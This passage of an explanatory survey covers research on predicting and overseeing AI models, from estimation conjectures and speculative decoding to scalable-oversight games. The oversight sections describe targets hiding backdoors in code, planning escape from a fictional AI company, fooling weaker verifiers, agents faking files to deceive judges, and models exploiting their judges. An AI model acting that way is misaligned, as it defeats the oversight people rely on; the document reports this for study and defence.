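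The Alignment Research Center supports the conjecture with the example of a program that reads 100 bits and answers 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that it answers 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something about the program must cause it, and an explanation could identify that cause. For example, the answer might depend only on the first ten bits, and the program happens to answer 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator that uses this fact can run the 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the computation that sampling needs.

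To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC's full version of the conjecture requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The conjecture is unproved, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Christiano and colleagues also found an obstacle for estimators of this general kind. In one problem, calculating an estimate that meets a natural standard of accuracy is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

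The conjecture allows the explanation to be about as long as the network's own description, so it would not give a small verifier a small model of its target. ARC expects that people may find the explanation as hard to understand as the network itself. Finding it may also require a record of the whole training run and as much computing as the training itself. A developer could supply both, but an outside inspector with only the finished weights could not.

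### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on random weights, whose small effects mostly cancel out. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a high-order cumulant that would be negligible in a random network may be essential to a trained network's behaviour. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the final set of weights.

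The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also analysed a few tiny networks in detail. Its *AlgZoo* describes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 weights, reads two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC worked out this error rate from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC's estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

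ARC's researchers have not yet matched sampling by analysing a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. But most of the remaining neurons have many connections and no clear role, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. Compact proofs cover somewhat larger trained networks, but they guarantee only a minimum accuracy.

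A language model would add two more difficulties. The inputs to ARC's networks follow a known formula, but what people type into a chatbot can be described only by a large collection of examples. Also, nobody has a definition of a catastrophic answer as exact as "exceeds 3". ARC proposes to use a detector built from other AI models, estimate how often the target's answers would trigger it, and train the target until that estimate is very small. ARC acknowledges that a target smarter than the detector could learn to fool the detector. Even a perfect estimate would then leave out the failures that the detector misses.

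## Experiments in which one model predicts what another will do

A verifier can also learn to predict a target from examples of its behaviour, without working out how the network produces it. These experiments test whether the verifier can reproduce that behaviour, fully or in some weaker sense. Most of the data comes from engineering work whose only aim was to make chatbots faster.

### Speculative decoding

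A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens. The large target model checks all these guesses in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. The resulting text is as if the target had generated it alone, so the share of guesses it accepts measures how well the small model predicts the large one.

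In the greedy version, both models always choose the token they rate most likely, and the target accepts a guess only if it matches its own choice. In the sampling version, the models choose at random according to their probabilities. If the target gives a token probability p and the draft gives it probability q, the target accepts the guess with probability

min(1, p/q).

The average chance that the target accepts a guess is then 1 − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) explains this standard result. Suppose the target would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model would write "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. TV is 0.2, so the target accepts 80% of guesses on average.

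In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) had a draft model with 1.5 billion parameters guess the output of a target model with 7 billion on 500 maths problems. In greedy mode, the draft matched the target's choice 91% to 94% of the time, and did no worse late in an answer than early on. Both models had been trained on answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In sampling mode, the target accepted an average of 3.9 of every 5 guesses from this draft, but only 2.7 from another draft of the same size from outside that family. Since the drafts were the same size, the difference came from what they had learned.

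Other drafters are far smaller than their targets, typically with 1% to 5% as many parameters, according to *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained drafters for six targets and measured the average number of tokens produced per round across chat, coding and maths prompts in sampling mode. The drafter proposed seven tokens per round, so a round could produce at most eight. Without a drafter, each pass of the target produces one token.

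| Target | Parameters | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.01 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 4.66 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 2.65 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 4.68 |

The largest target was the easiest to predict, although its drafter had a different design from the others. The scores in the table don't fall as the targets get larger, so size alone doesn't seem to make a system unpredictable.

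These drafters get help from the target, however. They read its activations, so they can use the processing it has already done on the text so far. The target also corrects each mistake immediately, so the drafter never has to continue from its own wrong guess. Without that help, small errors would add up over a whole answer. If a drafter predicted each token with 92% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get 100 tokens in a row right only about once in 4,000 attempts.

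### Which tokens the draft misses

Meng sorted the tokens by type. The target model accepted at least 93% of the numbers and mathematical operators proposed by each draft model. The draft models did worse on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it reconsiders its work. In greedy mode, the first draft model matched the target on 75% of these words, and the draft model from the other family matched it on 37%.

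Such words make up only 0.85% of the text. A draft model that missed every one of them would lose less than one percentage point from its average score, yet it would fail to predict every point where the target changes course. The same applies to rare dangerous behaviour. If a target adds a line of malicious code to one program in 10,000, a draft model that never predicts the line will score almost exactly as well as one that predicts it every time.

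Some drafters cannot predict rare tokens. To save time, engineers limit the vocabulary of EAGLE-3, a widely used type of drafter, to the most frequent tokens, which gives all others a probability of zero. Samarin and colleagues used EAGLE-3 drafters for five of their six targets.

A high score can even accompany a failure. On 46 of Meng's 500 problems, the target fell into checking its own work over and over until it reached the length limit. The draft predicted these stretches with nearly 99% accuracy, and all 46 final answers were wrong. (Meng left these problems out of the figures of 91% to 94%.)

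A draft can fail the greedy test even when its probabilities are almost exactly right, for example if the target rates two words at 51% and 49% and the draft reverses them. In sampling mode, which gives credit for close probabilities, the target accepted 79% of the first draft's guesses at words like "wait" and 44% of the other draft's. So near ties explain some of the greedy misses, but the models also differed in when they reconsidered.

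Engineers sometimes loosen the test to accept more guesses, for instance by allowing any token that the target scores nearly as high as its top choice. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) compares five loosened rules and finds that the ones that save the most work also lose the most accuracy, so at least some of the strict rule's rejections were protecting accuracy.

Acceptance also depends on the task. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, divided ten benchmarks by how uncertain the target was about its next token. With a 4-billion-parameter target, one drafter averaged 5.76 tokens per step on the more predictable half and 4.21 on the rest. The most and least predictable benchmarks were both about computer code, so subject alone is a poor guide to predictability. Lower uncertainty does not always mean higher acceptance. In Abdellatif (2026), *Acceptance Dynamics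 Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, a 1.1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter one, and casual chat had both the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance.

Using random tokens as prompts, a common shortcut, can also distort the score. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) warn against it in *SPEED-Bench* because the target may detect that the prompt is noise and give a stock reply, which is very easy to predict.

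Knowing in advance which predictions are doubtful would help a verifier. The drafter described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a component that estimates how likely the target is to accept each guess, and the system uses these estimates to decide how many guesses to check. The developers also keep training the drafter while they train the target, because a drafter trained on an earlier version would gradually become less accurate as the target changed.

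### Behavior Forecasters

Some predictors forecast a general feature of the target's behaviour instead of its exact words. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models they call Behavior Forecasters to read one run of a target and predict two things:

- Consistency: how likely the target is to give the same answer if it runs again on the same prompt.
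- Sensitivity: how much less likely that answer becomes if someone removes a particular part of the prompt.

Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To find the true values, they ran it ten times on each prompt and, for sensitivity, ten more times on each shortened version. The prompts asked it to judge factual claims and to solve logic puzzles and maths word problems. Each forecaster started as a copy of the target with a new output layer and was trained on these results.

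For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger general models, read the same runs and did the same forecasting task without being trained for it. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor put all the cases in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

| Predictor | Sensitivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 |
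| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 |
| Forecaster that started from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo, untrained, reading its own run | 0.226 | 0.159 |

The forecaster's lead was small for sensitivity and large for consistency. The forecaster also led on both tasks with a second target, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. But on factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted consistency slightly better than the forecaster (0.607 against 0.580), and on maths word problems the forecaster scored only 0.140.

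Levy and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs to start from the target's own weights to do well. But they compared this only with starting from random weights, so we don't know whether a different trained model of the same size would have done just as well. The forecaster that started from random weights had no initial knowledge of language, yet after training on the target's runs it predicted consistency better than either of the large general models. Familiarity with the target therefore helped more than general ability in predicting consistency, though the general models were better at predicting sensitivity.

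The forecasters' training did not carry over well to new kinds of question. When Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three sets of prompts and tested them on the third, their scores for consistency ranged from 0.005 to 0.242. Further training on the third set raised the scores to between 0.193 and 0.539. A developer would have to collect new runs of the target whenever people began using it for something different.

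The forecaster makes its prediction in one pass and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Levy and colleagues estimate for the general models, but it is as large as its target. Its training data also limits what it can learn about rare behaviour. Ten runs will usually contain no example of something the target does once in a thousand runs, so the forecaster would learn to predict perfect consistency on such a prompt.

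### Forecasting activity inside the network

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) predicted a model's activations on its answer before it had written anything. Their main target was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. Each of its layers produces 4,096 activations for every token it reads or writes. He and Jiralerspong averaged one layer's activations over the whole answer and trained small networks to predict this average from the activations on the prompt.

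The researchers trained their predictors on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with four answers to each. The best of the main predictors had 134 million parameters, about 1.5% of the target's size. On new prompts from the same source, its R² was 0.874, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than giving the same average for every prompt. A simple linear formula reached 0.784, so a large part of the relationship between prompt and answer is fairly simple. On two other collections of prompts, the best predictor scored 0.731 and 0.684.

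An average over a whole answer doesn't record the order of the words, so the forecast can't be turned back into text. The average can also obscure short but important passages, since a ten-token line of malicious code contributes only 1% of it in a 1,000-token answer. The forecast also averages over different possible answers. If the target refuses a request half the time and complies half the time, the forecast will fall between the two and may correspond to neither.

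He and Jiralerspong dealt with the last problem by training other networks to forecast the spread of possible answers. The better network's ranking of prompts by how much the answers varied had a correlation of 0.829 with the actual ranking, but it overestimated the average variation by about half. With another target, Gemma 4, the same kind of network could barely rank prompts by variation, though its forecasts of the average were good.

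Even so, the summary kept some useful information. Using prompts designed to bring out strange behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained simple detectors on the activations of real answers and then applied the detectors to the forecasts. For each of four groups of behaviour, including deception and self-harm, this method gave a better warning than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, although some improvements were small. A verifier could use such a warning to decide which prompts need closer attention, but it would still have to read the answer to find out what the target had done.

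The predictor's small size is somewhat misleading, because the 9-billion-parameter target does the work of reading the prompt. In another experiment, an older 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, did the reading instead:

| Target whose activity was forecast | R² using the target's own reading | R² using Qwen2.5's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.846 | 0.819 |

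A smaller model from a different company captured most of the information useful for forecasting Gemma's average activity. One likely reason is that the prompt largely determines an answer's subject, language and format, which any competent model can recognise. Training the predictor still required Gemma's activations, which someone with access only to the finished chatbot could not obtain.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

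The philosophical argument is that no intelligent system can predict its own deliberation with certainty. Experiments can test the weaker claim that a model has some advantage over outsiders in predicting itself.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character. For each model, they also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Models could also predict their own behaviour after the researchers had deliberately changed it. The advantage in self-prediction appeared only on simple tasks.

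A model that predicts itself has the same weights as its target, so it may be doing part of the computation that would produce the real answer. This would explain its advantage without assuming the model has any special insight into itself, and a separate copy of the model should have the same advantage.

Later results are mixed. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 openly released models on grammar and word prediction, without training them for the task. They found no evidence that a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. When Levy and colleagues asked OLMo to read its own run and forecast its behaviour, it did far worse than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. This is a weak test of self-knowledge, because OLMo is also a much weaker reader. But the trained forecaster started from the same weights and did far better,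 so OLMo could not use whatever in those weights helped the forecaster when it was simply asked for a forecast.

He and Jiralerspong's results suggest a modest advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3.5's own processing of a prompt predicted Qwen3.5's activity somewhat better than Qwen2.5's processing did. Because the comparison used activations instead of questions, it shows that the information is present but not that the model could report it.

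### How closely a student copies its teacher

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the compression argument is right, no student can imitate its teacher perfectly, because it would then be a small, complete model of the teacher. Drafters are distilled students, and their scores show that they are still imperfect.

Their size is one possible reason. Samarin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve can't match all the peaks, so the training objective determines which errors it makes. The usual objective, Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises the curve for giving too little probability to anything the distribution could produce. The fitted curve is therefore wide and flat, and overlaps the distribution by only 50.2%. Training directly for overlap raises this to 60.2%. Real drafters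 trained on a combination of the two objectives produced up to 8.2% more tokens per round than those trained on the usual one.

A verifier may need a student that predicts rare behaviour well, even if its average predictions are worse. If the teacher does something once in a thousand times, a student that never predicts it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overlap. Training the student to be the best average predictor therefore does little to teach it about rare behaviour.

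Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In 2021, Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that students often differed considerably from their teachers even when they were large enough to match them exactly. The team attributed much of the gap to the difficulty of finding the right weights through training.

Extra training doesn't always help either. Meng trained the 1.5-billion-parameter draft further to match the target on 10,279 correct solutions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Tokens per round rose from 5.06 to 5.08 in greedy mode and fell from 4.99 to 4.96 in sampling mode. Meng also trained a version with extra emphasis on words like "wait". In a smaller test, its agreement with the target on those words fell from 64.5% to 55.1%, apparently because it had learned to use them in the wrong places. Meng suggests that the target's choice at these points may be close to a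 toss-up, but the experiment doesn't establish this, and more extensive training might have worked better.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

A small model that can't copy a large one might need only a little information from it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), using a version of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its family, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Claude Opus 4.5, the largest, answered them, and Haiku then tried again. Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count.

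Each answer carries one bit, so Haiku received ten bits. A full answer from Opus to a school maths problem would take up to about 3,200 bits. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, the ten answers let Haiku correct 23% to 72% on standard benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

Most of this improvement did not come from Opus. As a baseline, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions. They also had Opus both write and answer the questions. The table shows the percentage of failures that Haiku corrected in each case.

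| Benchmark (problems) | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (110) | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Algebra (85) | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Geometry (51) | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Number theory (12) | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Multiple-choice science (15) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Competition maths (34) | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Short Python programs (44) | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
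| Humanity's Last Exam (206) | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku corrected about 107 when it answered its own questions and about 118 when Opus answered them. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. Opus saw the correct solution before answering, so the extra 11 corrections can't be credited to its knowledge alone. Some corrections may also be luck, because Haiku's answers vary between attempts and it had just got these problems wrong.

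Haiku seems to have struggled mainly with knowing what to ask. On the multiple-choice questions, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four options, yet Haiku corrected only 40% of its failures after asking ten. Having Opus write the questions clearly helped on the Python programs and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small, inconsistent gains.

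## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger one

Haiku gained little from Opus's ten answers, but a verifier may be able to check finished work that it couldn't produce itself. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker person or model supervises a stronger one. In a typical experiment, a weak model reads a stronger model's answers, and researchers count how often it judges them correctly.

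### Ratings for verifiers and targets

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between a verifier and a target that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the verifier's rating is V and the target's is T, the verifier wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((T − V)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a verifier 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

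Every pair of models played each game, and each model received one rating as the verifier and another as the target. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. To test this, they had models write programs for a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always moves to 6, 11, 16 and 21 will beat any opponent, however intelligent.

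They went on to study four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- Debate: the verifier judges a debate between two models (the targets).
- Mafia: five villagers (the verifiers) try to work out which player is secretly a killer (the target).
- Backdoor Code: the target adds hidden behaviour to a working program, and the verifier tries to spot it.
- Wargames: the target describes how it would escape from a fictional AI company, the verifier describes how it would prevent this, and a third model decides what happens.

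The last column of the table estimates how often the verifier succeeds when the target's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | Verifier's rating as general ability rises | Target's rating as general ability rises | Verifier's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the target's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
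| Wargames | Rises | Stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games. This difference helps explain why debate looks much safer than the others.

The games also differ in how the target benefits from greater ability. In Backdoor Code, stronger targets were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker targets. The verifier won by default if the target failed to produce a working backdoor, so the target's steep line mostly reflects programming skill. In Wargames, stronger targets did hardly any better than weak ones. The low success rate there suggests that weak verifiers lose to almost any opponent, largely regardless of the gap in ability.

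All these estimates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest targets barely won half their games against the weakest verifiers, so the 10.0% figure depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raise another problem with the Debate result. Every judge got questions of the same difficulty, so the stronger judges may have rated higher because they knew more of the answers. If so, their ratings are weak evidence of how well they could judge a debate on a question they couldn't answer.

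### Chains of overseers

A weak verifier might do better with help from models of intermediate strength. The verifier would check a model slightly stronger than itself, that model would check the next, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the individual checks' chances.

Suppose a game gives the verifier a 600-point advantage over a target of equal general ability, and both players' ratings rise point for point with general ability. Against a target 800 points stronger, the verifier is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. If four verification steps each cover 200 points instead, every verifier is 400 points ahead of its target. Each step succeeds 91% of the time, and all four succeed 68% of the time. A fifth step would not help, because the extra chance of failure would cancel out the benefit of smaller gaps.

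If the game favours neither side, a chain of checks is less likely to succeed than a single check. A single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200-point gaps both succeed only 6% of the time. A chain therefore helps only when checking is easier than deceiving for models of similar ability. The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

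The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound if the steps are dependent. It also assumes that a model that fails to deceive its verifier can then be trusted as a verifier. But a model can lose a game of Mafia and still be dishonest, so developers would need a way to correct the faults each check reveals.

### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

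In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models ranged from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the verifier accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

Most verifiers accepted most right answers, especially on easy problems. How often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on which model had made the mistake. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so a size disadvantage can't explain its failure.

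A verifier like this improves accuracy only slightly. If a target is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts all of the target's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, about 92% of the accepted answers are right.

Zhou and colleagues use individual cases to suggest why a verifier has more trouble detecting a strong model's errors. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself. A strong model may make one early mistake, such as overlooking a possibility, and then reason consistently from it, so the verifier finds no contradiction.

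They also compared a strong verifier, GPT-4o, with a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, by using each to filter answers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on medium-difficulty problems answered by weak or mid-strength models. The two verifiers did about equally well on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong models. This may be because neither helped much in those cases, typically raising the share of right answers by ten percentage points or less.

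Verifiers may struggle with hard problems partly because many of them solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This gives up the main advantage of checking over solving, and a verifier whose own answer is wrong will reject a correct one. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes the opposite error in newer reasoning models, which often worked out the answer themselves, found that it matched, and then endorsed or excused faulty steps in the solution. Another model classified this behaviour, and its labels agreed with human labels 74% of the time.

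### Combining weak verifiers

Several poor verifiers may be useful together if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines the scores of 33 models and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

Weaver estimates the verifiers' accuracy mainly from how often they agree, using very few answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose that three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether the answer they are checking is right or wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. The first two will agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the last two on 62%. For any two verifiers with accuracies a and b,

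2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three agreement rates give three equations with three unknowns, so anyone who knows that the verifiers beat chance can solve for their accuracies. But if the verifiers make the same mistakes, this method overestimates their accuracies. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more verifiers brought diminishing gains, which they attribute to shared biases on hard problems.

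They tested Weaver by having Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and letting Weaver choose one answer. On average across four benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Let Weaver choose | 87.7% |
| Let a perfect verifier choose | 91.9% |

Weaver's verifiers had between 7 and 72 billion parameters each, so together they were far larger than the model they judged. The researchers therefore trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. They report in one part of the paper that it kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, and in another that it kept 98.2%. It cut the computation for checking answers by 99.97%, and the total, including generating the answers, by about 97%.

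This verifier has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, and it outputs only a score, so it could not write the answers it judges. But it learned from the scores of much larger verifiers. The researchers trained it on 80% of one task's data and tested it on the rest, so the test gives no evidence that it would work on a different kind of task. Choosing the best of 100 answers is also easier than deciding whether one answer is safe to use, since the verifier only has to rank one right answer above all the wrong ones.

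### Confirmation bias

People who check an AI system usually know that it is right most of the time, which can affect how they look for mistakes. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to a model that had answered 75% of the same questions correctly. They would have done better to accept all the model's original answers.

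In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found something that supported one of the model's claims. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

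In the first study, showing people arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

An earlier experiment found that people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This works only as long as people can answer some questions that the chatbot can't.

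Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied prior beliefs with newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and a person chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When people instead questioned a single model that argued for one side, their accuracy did not improve. Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the debate, with more weight on confident votes, raised the group's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

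Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other trials, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. This is weaker evidence about bias, since a model may defend a belief simply because it was told to.

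AI judges can be misled even when they have access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to check an agent's work. A single false note attributed to an authority still reversed up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had previously got right. Some judges found the decisive evidence, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

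Formal verification can make a verdict depend less on the judge's impressions. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents engaging in six kinds of deception. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and explanations. Judges that used formal checks stayed above 90% accuracy, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge did well on 72-billion-parameter agents. This approach needs claims that a program, such as the Lean kernel, can check.

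Monitors of AI agents often read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Known answers and modest gaps

Researchers can score a verifier only if they know which of its verdicts are right, so they mostly use exam questions, puzzles and programs with tests. A verifier's score on these tasks may not predict how well it judges a research plan or business strategy whose quality nobody can establish independently.

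The stronger model is also often only somewhat stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge decide if a stronger model's answer is right. The critic was another copy of the stronger model and could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, compared with when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer.

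| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The models' solve rates differ by at most about 13 percentage points in the coding pairs and by much more in logic, yet the critic helped in logic. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Neither condition held where the critic made no difference. They regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs.

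Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the theory of debate, however, the back-and-forth narrows a dispute to one easy question. These judges may have needed this narrowing less because they could already see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

Experiments like these can't easily separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of the gap between the judge and its target. If ability matters, a good verifier might remain useful as targets improve, but if the gap matters, it will get worse at judging them. Separating the two explanations requires comparing different judges that have similar gaps to their targets. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examines this question in models that learn during training to exploit their judge. In its main experiments, however, the judges were between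 1 and 16 times as large as the models they scored, so none tested a judge weaker than its target. Judges of the same size from different model families also gave widely different results.

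## Behaviour found in released systems that nobody had foreseen

The compression argument ends with a prediction that some of a target's behaviour will come as a surprise. AI developers' own reports describe many surprises, but a surprise can have several causes:

- Nobody looked: an ordinary test would have revealed the behaviour, but no one ran it.
- Too rare: people ran relevant tests, but the behaviour was too infrequent, or its effect too small, for those tests to reveal it.
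- Out of reach: no verifier of the same capacity could have foreseen the behaviour, however well it used that capacity.

Only surprises that were out of reach would support the compression argument.

### Searching for strange behaviour

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly released models. Some are fairly harmless, such as inventing a name for the user or answering an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Others are dangerous, including replies that encouraged self-harm. The researchers, from the AI research organisation Transluce, found them in four steps:

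1. Choose a type of behaviour, such as harmful advice or false claims about what the model has done.
2. Search for single prompts that trigger it. One method uses access to the model's internals and changes a prompt little by little to bring the behaviour closer. The other generates a large number of prompts and tests them all.
3. Have Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, judge each answer using a list of yes-or-no questions.
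4. Group similar prompts into patterns, and run the model many more times to measure how often each behaviour occurs.

The search tended to exploit gaps in the judge's questions. With an early version of the questions about self-harm, the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. So people labelled samples by hand, and a language model rewrote the questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

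Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others almost every time. Even at 1%, running the prompt 300 times gives a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so it is easy to find once someone has the right prompt. These rates don't show how often users encounter the behaviour, because that depends on how often people send such prompts.

Gemma 4 31B, the judge, was also one of the six targets, so it was no larger than at least one of the systems it judged. It recognised the answers after the search had made the models produce them, rather than predicting them, but that is enough to warn a developer before release. A verifier of this size that could run the target could have found any of the 1,300 patterns. Either nobody had looked for a given pattern or it was too rare to appear in earlier tests.

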